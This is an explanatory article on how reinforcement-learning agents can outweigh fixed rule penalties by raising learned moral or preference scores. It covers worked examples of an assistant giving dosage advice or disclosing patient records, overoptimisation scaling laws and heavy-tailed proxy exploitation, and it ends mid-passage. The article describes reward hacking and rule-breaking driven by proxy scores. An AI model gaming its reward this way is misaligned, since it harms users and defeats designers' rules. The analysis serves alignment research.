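# How AI agents offset rule violations by raising learned moral scores, and what prevents it

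## What does an agent maximise when rule penalties and a learned moral score are added together?

Some AI agents learn to act by maximising a learned moral score minus a fixed penalty for each explicit rule they break. The score comes from a separate model that has learned from many human judgments to rate how morally good an action is. An agent can therefore offset the penalty for breaking a rule, and end with a higher total, if its moral score rises by more than the penalty.

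Suppose a chat assistant works under the rule "do not offer medical advice", at 3 points per violation. A user in pain asks how many tablets she can take. Answer A sends her to a pharmacist. Answer B names a dose and surrounds it with several sentences of sympathy. Both are on topic and earn 6 points for that. The moral scoring model rates A at 1 and B at 5, perhaps because warm answers did well in the human judgments behind it. With these made-up figures the totals are:

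| | Task reward | Learned moral score | Violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Answer B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

B wins by a point. In symbols, the assistant maximises

U = T + M − λV

where U is the blended objective, T the task reward, M the learned moral score, V the number of violations and λ (lambda) the penalty for each one.

The setting is usually reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. T is the reward the agent would receive without any ethical terms, such as points in a game. The designer chooses λ. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), for instance, gives its agents a game's ordinary reward and a penalty of 10 for every step on which they commit a violation. It uses no learned moral score, so it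 has only the T and λV terms of the formula.

When rule penalties and the moral score are simply added, the objective depends only on their averages. An agent that breaks one rule in every episode loses as much on average as an agent that breaks ten rules in one episode out of ten, so the two rank equally if nothing else differs. Someone who wants the very bad episode to count more heavily has to add that to the objective separately.

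### Who decides what counts as a violation

V is the output of a violation detector, which may be a hand-written program or another trained model. Even for a program, deciding whether a rule was broken can be complicated. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives the example of a rule that a car must not stop on the road. A taxi company's model adds an exception because taxis need to let passengers in and out. The law enforcement model removes that exception if there is a parking spot nearby or the road is high-speed. The program combines these arguments, determines which survive, and records a violation only if the car stopped and no exception remains. The same stop can therefore incur a penalty of λ or no penalty, depending on whose arguments the designer included.

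A learned detector adds errors of its own. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for Sparrow, a question-answering dialogue agent from DeepMind. The researchers asked people to lure Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and then to rate whether it had done so. They used 14,576 of these dialogues to train and test a classifier that takes a conversation and a rule and returns the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. If a designer multiplies λ by such a probability, a violation that the detector puts at 0.4 loses the agent 1.2 points in the tablet example, not 3. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another on some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

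### How comparisons become a moral score

M usually starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a model learns to give each answer a number that accounts for the picks. The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning paired contests into strengths. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the version that language model developers use:

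P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M_B − M_A))

Equal scores give 50 per cent. The 4-point gap in the tablet example gives 98 per cent, so the scoring model predicts that about 49 people in 50 would call B the morally better answer. A gap of 3, the size of the penalty, gives 95 per cent. With everything else equal, B's higher moral score therefore outweighs the penalty for its violation once the predicted preference for B passes 95 per cent.

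The developer takes a language model, attaches a small layer that outputs a single number, and feeds it the chosen and the rejected answer. Training raises the chosen answer's number relative to the rejected answer's, so that the model's predicted probabilities fit the recorded picks as well as possible. The picks are noisy. Sparrow's raters, for example, agreed with one another 67 per cent of the time when they chose the best of three answers.

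The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both, making them 101 and 105, does not change the predicted preference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that the amount added can even differ for each question without changing the fit. The score therefore has no natural zero, so a moral score of 5 does not mean that an answer is good, nor a negative score that it is bad.

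This shift doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because it cancels and B's total is still one point higher. But if an agent collects M at every step, adding a constant to each score rewards it for making the episode longer. The shift also matters if a designer does anything to the score besides adding it, such as capping it or multiplying it by zero.

The learned score has no natural maximum either. As the gap between two answers' scores grows, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, so when people always prefer one answer, a wider gap always fits slightly better. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops, commonly after a single pass through the data according to Lambert, and the point where it stops has no moral meaning. Wang and colleagues give an example from the upper end of the scale, in which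 one answer beats an already good reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. A human reader would see little difference between the two, but their Bradley-Terry scores are 2.3 points apart, about the same increase as it takes to go from a 50 per cent preference to a 91 per cent one. That would offset most of the penalty for a 3-point violation.

Developers can set the zero point by convention. For Sparrow's preference scores, Glaese and colleagues added a training term that pulls the sum of the scores in each comparison towards zero. This centres the scores on zero but doesn't set how far apart they are, since 50 and −50 also sum to zero.

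The rule penalty is fixed at zero when the agent keeps the rules and at λ when it breaks one, whatever the learned score is. The learned score can offset even a λ of 10, which may seem safe to a designer because a 10-point gap corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one, far beyond what any set of human comparisons could establish. The scoring model can still output such a gap, and hard optimisation tends to find the answers for which it does.

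### What training does with the total

A policy is the agent's way of choosing what to do. A game player's policy sets which move it makes in each position, and a chat assistant's sets how likely it is to give each possible answer. If the assistant starts out giving answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent, training on U changes those percentages.

Developers usually restrain the change with a second penalty, on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from where it began. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If the assistant began by splitting its answers 90–10, the divergence is zero if the split is unchanged, 0.51 if it has moved to 50–50, and 1.76 if it has moved to 10–90.

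Wang and colleagues recall that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(U/γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight on the divergence, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. B's one-point lead raises its share of answers from 10 per cent to 23 per cent when γ is 1, and to 94 per cent when γ is 0.2. The KL penalty therefore limits the move towards the rule-breaking answer without changing which answer has the higher total. The penalty does not depend on the rules, so it would limit a move towards better conduct just as much.

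M is also only a stand-in for what the designers care about. A proxy score is the learned score that training optimises, and a gold score is a separate standard that represents the true target in an experiment. In the tablet example, B has a proxy score of 5 and A has a proxy score of 1. If pharmacists read both answers carefully and marked B well below A, their marks could serve as the gold score.

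Panels are expensive, so researchers often judge results with a second model. Wang and colleagues optimised against small scoring models of 220 million parameters, then judged the results partly with a much larger model that was trained on the same human comparisons but not used in the optimisation. A separate judge like this can expose a policy that exploits quirks of the small model. It is less likely to catch errors in the comparisons, since both models learned from them.

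### Systems that add the terms

AJAR ("A Judging Agents-based RL-framework") is a design that Alcaraz helped to develop before the thesis, which describes it. Each moral value has its own judging program, or judge, which holds a set of arguments about the agent's conduct and a record of which arguments defeat which. After every action, the judge finds the arguments that apply, discards the defeated ones, and divides the number in the agent's favour by the total number for and against. If none remain on either side, the score is 0.5. For example, a judge for environmental sustainability gives a score of 0 if only "high gas emissions" applies. If "not often activated" also applies, it defeats that argument, which leaves none for or against the agent, and the score rises to 0.5. A final function combines the judges' scores with the task reward.

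AJAR's moral term comes from judges using arguments written by experts, rather than from learning, and under this scoring rule each judge's score is at most 1. Alcaraz objects that AJAR still puts morality and task on one scale. He considers trading one against the other tolerable when an ethical question calls for compromise, but wrong for norms, because norms are obligations. He adds that if the reward has no upper limit, no penalty can guarantee that an agent will never gain overall from a violation.

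Language model developers have added terms in a similar way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) adds a learned helpfulness score to a safety score fitted to written rules. Under one such rule, a refusal loses a point for each fault, such as a judgmental tone. In an example from Wang and colleagues that adds two learned scores, one answer beats its reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two properties, say helpfulness and harmlessness. Another does so only 45 per cent of the time on the first property but 99 per cent on the second. The two answers' raw scores add up to the same total, so training does not favour the answer that is good on both.

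Sparrow is the older and better documented case. Its reward was a learned preference score plus the average of its rule scores, minus small penalties for length and a large one for malformed text. The preference score reflected which reply people liked best, so it is similar to M but not strictly a moral score. Preference scores have no fixed range and rule scores run from 0 to 1, so Glaese and colleagues rescaled each by its running average and spread before adding them.

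Rescaling makes the penalty for a violation depend on how common violations are. If a detector outputs only 0 or 1 and the agent breaks the rule in half its answers, the penalty for each violation is 2 standard deviations of that rule's score. If the agent breaks the rule in one answer out of ten, the penalty is about 3.3. Averaging then divides this penalty by the number of rules. Sparrow had 23, so the penalty in the second case would shrink to about a seventh of a standard deviation, which a modest gain in preference would offset.

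Training Sparrow on preference alone made people like its answers much more, but also raised the rate of rule violations. Training on the combined reward brought the rate down, and the final system broke the targeted rule in 8 per cent of conversations in which people were trying to make it do so. There was no improvement on five rules, including the one against medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes, including that Sparrow often found convincing search results to support a medical answer and that they had collected less data for some of the rules. They also note that many of the people who supplied the preference judgments had never done the rule-rating task, and may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it. To the extent that they did, the violations themselves would have raised the preference score.

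## How can a higher moral score pay for a broken rule?

A violation pays when it gains the agent more than λ. The gain is the difference between the best answer that breaks the rule and the best answer that keeps it. For a single violation, the agent comes out ahead when

(T_break − T_keep) + (M_break − M_keep) > λ

where T is the task reward and M the learned moral score of each answer. In the tablet example, the task rewards were equal and the rule-breaking answer had a moral score 4 points higher, which was more than the penalty of 3. A violation that gained 2 points of task reward and 2 of moral score would have paid just as well. The moral score has offset the penalty if the violation would not have paid without it.

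Even agents that have only a task reward can gain by breaking a rule if the penalty is smaller than the reward for breaking it. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, one set of agents plays Craftax, a survival game, under a rule against killing harmless creatures such as cows. A kill is worth about 2.5 points to the agent. With no penalty, the agent killed at least one creature in 95 per cent of its games. A penalty of 1 point per kill reduced this only to 76 per cent, while a penalty of 10 reduced it to about 1 per cent.

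### How large the penalty has to be

Raising the penalty worked in Craftax, but as Alcaraz points out, no penalty is certain to be large enough if the reward has no upper limit. He compares this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. In a finite example from his thesis, a self-driving taxi's expected reward is 100 points if it stops illegally to pick up a customer, and 60 if it drives on to a nearby parking spot at the legal speed. A designer who simply subtracted a penalty would need one above 40 points for the legal choice to score higher.

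Other work shows that a large enough penalty can keep violations to a minimum under certain conditions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, draws on an earlier proof about weighted sums of task reward and punishment. If some policy minimizes violations from every starting point, there is a finite weight on the punishment at which every policy with the highest total also minimizes them. Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man in which eating a ghost breaks a rule but earns 200 points. The weighted punishment cut ghosts eaten per game from 0.85 to 0.14.

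The ghosts that the agent still ate were not offsets. Neufeld also trained an agent that puts the rule first and uses the game's points only to choose between equally compliant actions. This agent does not trade a violation for 200 points, yet it learned the same behaviour and ate just as many ghosts. Neufeld's conclusion that the size of the punishment is irrelevant is consistent with the offset condition, because the method multiplies the punishment by a separate weight that has to be large enough. The penalty λ corresponds to the product of the two.

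*Safe Value Functions* poses the same problem for controllers that must avoid failure, such as a robot that must not fall.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines when subtracting a constant penalty for reaching a failure state makes the best controller under that penalty also the best safe one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that a large enough penalty achieves this for an agent that only maximises its total reward. If the agent also earns a bonus for varied behaviour, a larger penalty can push the risk of failure below any chosen level, but is not guaranteed to eliminate it. The proof relies on the value of unsafe actions falling without limit as the penalty grows, while the value of safe actions stays above a fixed minimum. The proof would fail if the reward for unsafe actions could always grow to match the penalty.

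The penalty also has to be large enough for the most tempting situation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calculates the smallest weight on moral obligations that makes a simulated agent rescue people from drowning when it should. The weight has to be 3.56 to cover every situation, because that much is needed when the agent has almost reached its own goal and must turn back for a rescue.

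A designer who uses a learned moral score can rarely do this calculation. It requires knowing the largest advantage that any rule-breaking answer could have over the best rule-keeping one, and nobody can list all the answers a language model might give. The designer could set a very large penalty to be safe, but *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training agents under constraints, warns that large penalties can make training noisier and agents overly cautious.

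According to *CSPO*, a smooth penalty, such as one that grows with the square of the excess over a limit, typically matches a strict limit only as its weight goes to infinity. For example, if an agent gains 2 points per unit of excess and loses 10 times the square of the excess, it does best at 0.1 units over the limit. Doubling the weight halves the excess to 0.05, but no finite weight removes it. A fixed penalty for every violation avoids this problem because even the smallest violation subtracts the full λ.

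### Why an unlimited score is not enough

Even if a moral score has no maximum, extra points give the agent no reason to break a rule when it can collect the same points without breaking it. The points cancel when the agent compares the two options, so it breaks the rule only if the violation's other gains exceed λ.

A constructed example shows the difference. A hospital's assistant works under the rule "do not disclose a patient's record", with λ = 5, and a worried caller asks about a patient. The moral scoring model gives a refusal 2 points and a disclosure 1 point, then adds 0.8 for each reassuring phrase. A refusal has room for at most four such phrases, because it contains little to reassure the caller about. A disclosure has room for 12, because every detail from the record gives the assistant something to be kind about. Both answers earn the same task reward, so the totals leave it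 out:

| Answer | Base score | Reassuring phrases | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 4 phrases | 2 | 3.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Disclosure, 12 phrases | 1 | 9.6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Refusal, if 12 phrases were possible | 2 | 9.6 | 0 | 11.6 |

The disclosure scores 0.4 points higher than the four-phrase refusal. Break-even is at 11.5 phrases, so a disclosure needs at least 12 to outscore that refusal.

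If the refusal could also contain 12 phrases, it would score 6 points higher, five from the penalty and one from its higher base score. The lead would be the same with 100 phrases in each answer, or with none. The moral score could then rise without limit and the assistant would still score higher by keeping the record private.

With the refusal limited to four phrases, any penalty above 5.4 would prevent the disclosure. But each further phrase that only the disclosure can use raises the necessary penalty by 0.8, so at 20 phrases it would be 11.8. If there were no limit to these phrases, no fixed penalty would be enough, and Alcaraz's objection would apply in full.

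### When the extra points do not cancel

An agent can offset a broken rule with a higher moral score if breaking the rule makes higher scores possible, if its effort is limited and raising the score is easier than complying, or if the total only has to pass a threshold.

In the hospital example, the violation makes higher scores possible because the disclosure supplies the material for the extra phrases. A violation can also raise the total score by prolonging an interaction. If the caller hangs up after a refusal but stays for six more turns after a disclosure, and each turn has a moral score of 1, the disclosure adds 6 points and subtracts 5. The scale has no natural zero, so the same ordinary turns could instead score 0, and the 6 extra points would disappear.

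When effort is limited, an agent can offset a rule violation with good conduct even if good conduct and compliance are compatible. For example, an assistant might have ten steps to prepare a case summary. Removing the patient's identifying details takes eight steps, and the penalty for leaving them in is 5 points. Adding a considerate remark takes one step and earns 0.8 points. If the assistant skips the removal and spends those eight steps on remarks, it earns 6.4 points and loses 5, for a net gain of 1.4. If it had 18 steps and only ten useful remarks to make, it would remove the details and make all ten remarks.

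Training is also limited, so the policy may not learn the answer with the highest total. It may learn to add warm phrases long before it learns to recognise every kind of private detail. Training also reinforces only the answers that the policy produces, so if the policy never produces a long, reassuring refusal, training can't reinforce one, even though it would have the highest total.

A threshold removes the protection that cancelling gives. Some developers might, for instance, keep every answer that totals at least 5 as an example for further training. A disclosure with four reassuring phrases totals −0.8 and fails, but with 12 it totals 5.6 and passes, because the extra phrases offset the penalty. It would pass even if a refusal with 12 phrases were available at 11.6, because points above the threshold make no difference. If the developer then chooses among the passing answers by another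 standard, such as caller satisfaction, they could choose the disclosure.

### Breaking a rule now and recovering later

In the hospital example, the answer that breaks the rule also contains the phrases that offset the penalty. An agent that acts many times can instead break a rule at one step and collect the moral points at later ones. If the objective simply adds up the scores and penalties from every step, those later points favor breaking the rule only if they depend on the violation, because points the agent would have earned anyway add the same amount to the total either way.

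Points earned after a violation usually have to exceed the penalty to offset it, because reinforcement learning commonly discounts future rewards. If each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, an agent needs about 7.9 points 45 steps later to offset a penalty of 5.

Making amends is a difficult case because an assistant can do it only after breaking a rule. Once an assistant has disclosed a patient's record, its designers would want it to tell the patient and apologise, so an apology should score higher than silence. But if the apology adds more than 5 points to what the assistant would otherwise have earned, disclosing the record and then apologising scores higher overall than keeping it private.

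In logic, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises only when someone has broken another duty. Neufeld acknowledges that the Pac-Man system handles these obligations badly. An agent that skips its main duty receives the same punishment whether it then carries out the fallback duty or does something else. The agent therefore has no reason to break a rule just to make amends, but it also has no reason to make amends after breaking one. Neufeld suggests that penalties graded by how much of the rule set the agent has violated may be more appropriate.

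*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) deliberately lets an agent recover from a violation. The agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies each positive task reward by it. A low reputation also makes losses larger, up to double. A serious violation drops the reputation to 0, and compliant steps then restore it, slowly at first and faster later.

A setting called α controls how quickly the agent's reputation recovers. Going from 0 back to 1 takes 4 compliant steps when α is 10, 15 when it is 0.5 and 45 when it is 0.1. When α is 10, the reputation after each step is 0.001, 0.012, 0.141 and 1, so most of the recovery comes at the last step.

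Varys and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small grid world. The agent loses a point for each step and gains 100 at the goal, and a social norm tells it to stay off the lawn. They compare three routes, whose discounted totals are:

| α | Compliant steps to recover | Worst violation | Milder violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
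| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

When α is 10, the agent on the worst route crosses the lawn early and regains its full reputation just in time to collect the 100 points. When α is 5, its reputation has reached only 0.26 at the goal, so it collects 26 points before discounting. If recovery takes even one step longer, the worst route is no longer worth taking. The milder violation still earns more than the compliant route until α falls to 1.2.

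A traffic simulation gave a similar result. With α at 10 or 0.5, a simulated car crossed a busy junction in about 200 time steps, while simulated human drivers took 217 to 225. With α at 0.1, the car took about 225, and its driving showed no statistically significant difference from theirs.

In these experiments, the agent recovers from a violation rather than offsetting it with moral points. Its reputation multiplies the task reward, and it regains lost reputation by behaving normally, without doing anything especially good. It can violate only the social norms that the system learned from data, because the system replaces any action that breaks a written rule with the closest permitted one. The grid world still shows why timing matters. If most of the reward arrives at the end, an agent can break a norm early and regain its full reputation before it collects the reward.

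### Covering one case with many others

If an agent handles many separate cases, can choose its behaviour in each independently, and adds up the scores in a simple sum, good conduct in some cases gives it no reason to break a rule in another. For example, a thousand kind answers to other callers add the same amount to the total whether or not the assistant discloses the next caller's record.

Training, however, changes one policy that handles all the cases. A change that makes the assistant more forthcoming might raise its moral score by 0.1 in each of 100 conversations and cause it to disclose a record in one of them. The assistant would gain 10 points and lose 5 for the disclosure, so training would favour the change. It would score higher if it were discreet in that one conversation and forthcoming in the others, but it may not have learned to distinguish that conversation from the rest.

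A limit on the average number of violations creates an offset more directly, because each case without a violation leaves room for one in another case. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* compares a Craftax agent under such a limit with one whose objective sets a budget of one violation for each game. Training adjusts the first agent's penalty until its average meets the limit of half a kill per game. The two agents had almost the same average game score, but the first killed more than one creature in 1.3 per cent of games, compared with 0.4 per cent for the second.

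That difference is small, but it was much larger under a rule against harvesting more than eight units of wood. With that rule, the agent with an average limit committed more than one violation in 55 per cent of games, compared with 10 per cent for the other agent. This result is less certain because each method had only three training runs and one run under the wood rule collapsed.

The paper accepts averaging where good behaviour at one time can make up for a violation at another, as with a limit on power or bandwidth. A data centre that uses too much electricity on Monday can use less on Tuesday and still meet its weekly target. But if an assistant discloses one patient's record, keeping other patients' records private does nothing for that patient.

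### Genuine and spurious offsets

An offset is genuine if the action is morally better by the amount scored, and spurious if only the score has risen. When the assistant surrounds a patient's private record with 12 reassuring phrases, the offset is almost certainly spurious. But a paramedic treating an unconscious patient might call the same assistant to ask about drug allergies. If disclosing the allergy scores 6 points more than refusing because it may save the patient's life, the offset is genuine, and most people would want the assistant to disclose it.

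We can't tell the two cases apart from the total, because 6 points count the same wherever they come from. One way to tell them apart is to remove the feature that raised the score and leave the rest of the action unchanged. The disclosure to the worried caller scores 9.6 points lower without its reassuring phrases. If careful readers see no moral difference between the two versions, those points came from the wording. The disclosure to the paramedic would keep its moral value without the kind words, but not if the assistant left out the allergy.

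A second check is to ask new judges to compare the rule-breaking action with the best rule-keeping one. They should know the likely consequences but ignore that a rule forbids the first action, since λ already accounts for that. The Bradley-Terry formula converts their choices into points on the same scale as the moral score.

In the hospital example, the moral scores before the penalty are 10.6 for the disclosure and 5.2 for the refusal. The gap of 5.4 predicts that 99.5 per cent of people would find the disclosure morally better. If only 60 per cent of the new judges agree, the genuine gain is about 0.4 points and the other 5 are spurious. If fewer than half agree, none of the gain is genuine.

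This check can expose a spurious offset with far fewer judgments than it needs to confirm a genuine one. If a 5-point gain were real, two or more of 20 independent judges would dissent less than 1 per cent of the time. But to establish a gain of that size with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 450 judgments in a row with no dissent.

Designers who choose a weighted sum may reasonably want moral good to offset some violations, because rules cannot anticipate every exception. Neufeld gives the example of a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, and argues that there is no reason to punish the parent. Neufeld's system handles this case with a second rule that overrides the speed limit, which works only if someone has thought to write it. A weighted sum can also allow for exceptions that nobody wrote down, because λ sets how much moral good is needed to justify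 a violation. If designers believe no amount of good would justify breaking a particular rule, they should not give it a finite penalty.

Even Alcaraz, who regards norms as obligations, allows some exceptions. His main design chooses the actions with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to break ties. He accepts that some people may find this too strict and offers a variant with a tolerance margin. In his example, an agent can earn 10 points with no violations, 15 with 0.2 expected violations, or 20 with one. The agent takes the 10 points under the strict design and the 15 with a margin of 0.3 violations.

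A weighted sum would also choose the 15 points if λ were between 6.25 and 25. But if the reward for the most serious violation rose from 20 points to 2,000, the weighted sum would choose that violation at any λ in this range. The tolerance margin would still exclude it, because the margin limits how much risk of a violation the agent may take, however large the reward.

The case for wanted offsets also assumes that the moral score is accurate for actions that break rules. With λ at 5 and equal task rewards, an agent should not make a disclosure that is really worth 4 points more than a refusal, but it will if the scoring model overrates the disclosure by 2 points. The agent should make a disclosure worth 6 points more, but won't if the model underrates it by 2. So even if the model overrates and underrates actions equally often, the violations the agent commits will include more overrated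 actions than underrated ones.

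## What happens to a learned score when it is optimised hard?

When an agent trains against a learned score, the score usually keeps rising, but the quality it is meant to measure tends to rise for a while and then level off or fall. Researchers call the decline overoptimisation. The penalty for breaking a rule stays at λ throughout training, but the moral points that offset it may reflect less and less actual moral quality.

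Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

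They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, which left the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model to get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the average gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, its top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The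 gold model can also score riddles wrongly, so a high gold score does not prove that an answer is good.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n this needs no experiment, because the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. They found that the gain in gold score, R, fits a different formula for each method:

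Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score improves early, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

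The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β exp(α/β − 1).

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion answers per question, so best-of-n becomes impractical long before that point. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4.

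Larger proxies have a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, so the difference comes almost entirely from β. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, though α and β followed no clean pattern. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

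Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

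### The same problem in newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If gold scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, they prove that the gain is at most

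σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of the gold scores, K the KL divergence that the designer allows, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

Suppose p is 1 per cent and the developer has 300,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 8.7, so allowing a divergence above 8.7 cannot raise this limit on the gain and only gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy. Collecting more data raises the limit very slowly. Doubling the limit would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

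In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly with the square root of log M, even with noise that flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, log M itself fitted about equally well, which would mean developers gain somewhat more gold score as M grows. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so their results don't show whether the law holds when training changes the policy.

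Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using language models as judges that read two stories and decided which was better. The judges were proxies for a gold standard, a larger model of the same family trained on Reddit votes. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with judges that answered at once reached a higher gold rating.

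The reasoning judges' policies also fell further after their peak, by 130 rating points on average against 60. One of them peaked at 803 and ended the run at 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. The largest policy under a reasoning judge peaked after about 130 training steps and the next largest after about 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size, but they located the peak by divergence rather than training steps, so the two findings may be compatible.

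Raychev and colleagues changed the training method along with the judge's format, so reasoning itself may not have caused the worse results. The gold ratings may also be unreliable. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the highest-rated point of training began with the same line. When a different model compared the two groups' stories, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

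A scoring model's accuracy on a fixed test is probably a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, likewise report that scoring models' results on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained on those models. So a designer who has checked that a moral scoring model agrees with people on 90 per cent of test cases has learned little about how reliable its scores will be once an agent is optimising against them.

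*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports the same decline in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate scoring model. The decline sometimes appears before training has gone through the data once. Retraining the scoring model on fresh human judgments slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey calls overoptimisation a structural guarantee, which goes further than the evidence, because two of the best policies in Raychev and colleagues' experiments had their highest gold rating at the last recorded step and might have peaked later or not at all.

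### How much of a gain is real

Picking the highest score favours answers that are good and also answers that the scoring model happens to overrate. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the learned score is the true value plus an independent error and both are normally distributed:

expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

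Var is the variance, the square of the spread. If the true values and the errors have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is real. That share rises to three quarters if the errors have a third of the variance of the true values.

In the patient-record example, the disclosure's moral score was 5.4 points higher than the refusal's, enough to outweigh the penalty of 5. The averages cancel when the formula is applied to the difference between two answers. If the errors and the true values had equal variances, the disclosure would really be only 2.7 points better, well short of the penalty. For the real difference to reach 5 points, the variance of the errors could be at most 8 per cent of the variance of the true values.

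A larger penalty would be enough if this were the only problem. With half of every gain real, a λ of 10 would require 5 real points. But the formula makes the idealised assumption that errors are unrelated to true value and equally large for every kind of answer. In this case, 9.6 of the disclosure's points came from reassuring phrases that a refusal has little room for. When the error is in the rule-breaking answer like this, 2.7 is probably too high, and no single correction to λ would suit every case.

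The formula also can't account for the fall in gold scores. It assumes that a constant share of any gain in score is real, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation will then lengthen answers well past the point where extra length helps.

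### Rare answers with extreme scores

How much harm hard optimisation can do depends on how often the learned score makes extreme errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Wealth has a heavy tail, with a few people thousands of times richer than average, but height does not, since nobody is even twice the average height.

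*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned score is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. The policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score.

To see how this works, suppose a policy raises the probability of answers scoring above some threshold t to 5/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 5 points or more, since 5/t times t is 5. What it pays in divergence depends on how rare such answers were to begin with. The table compares a heavy tail, where the starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light one, where the probability is e^−t:

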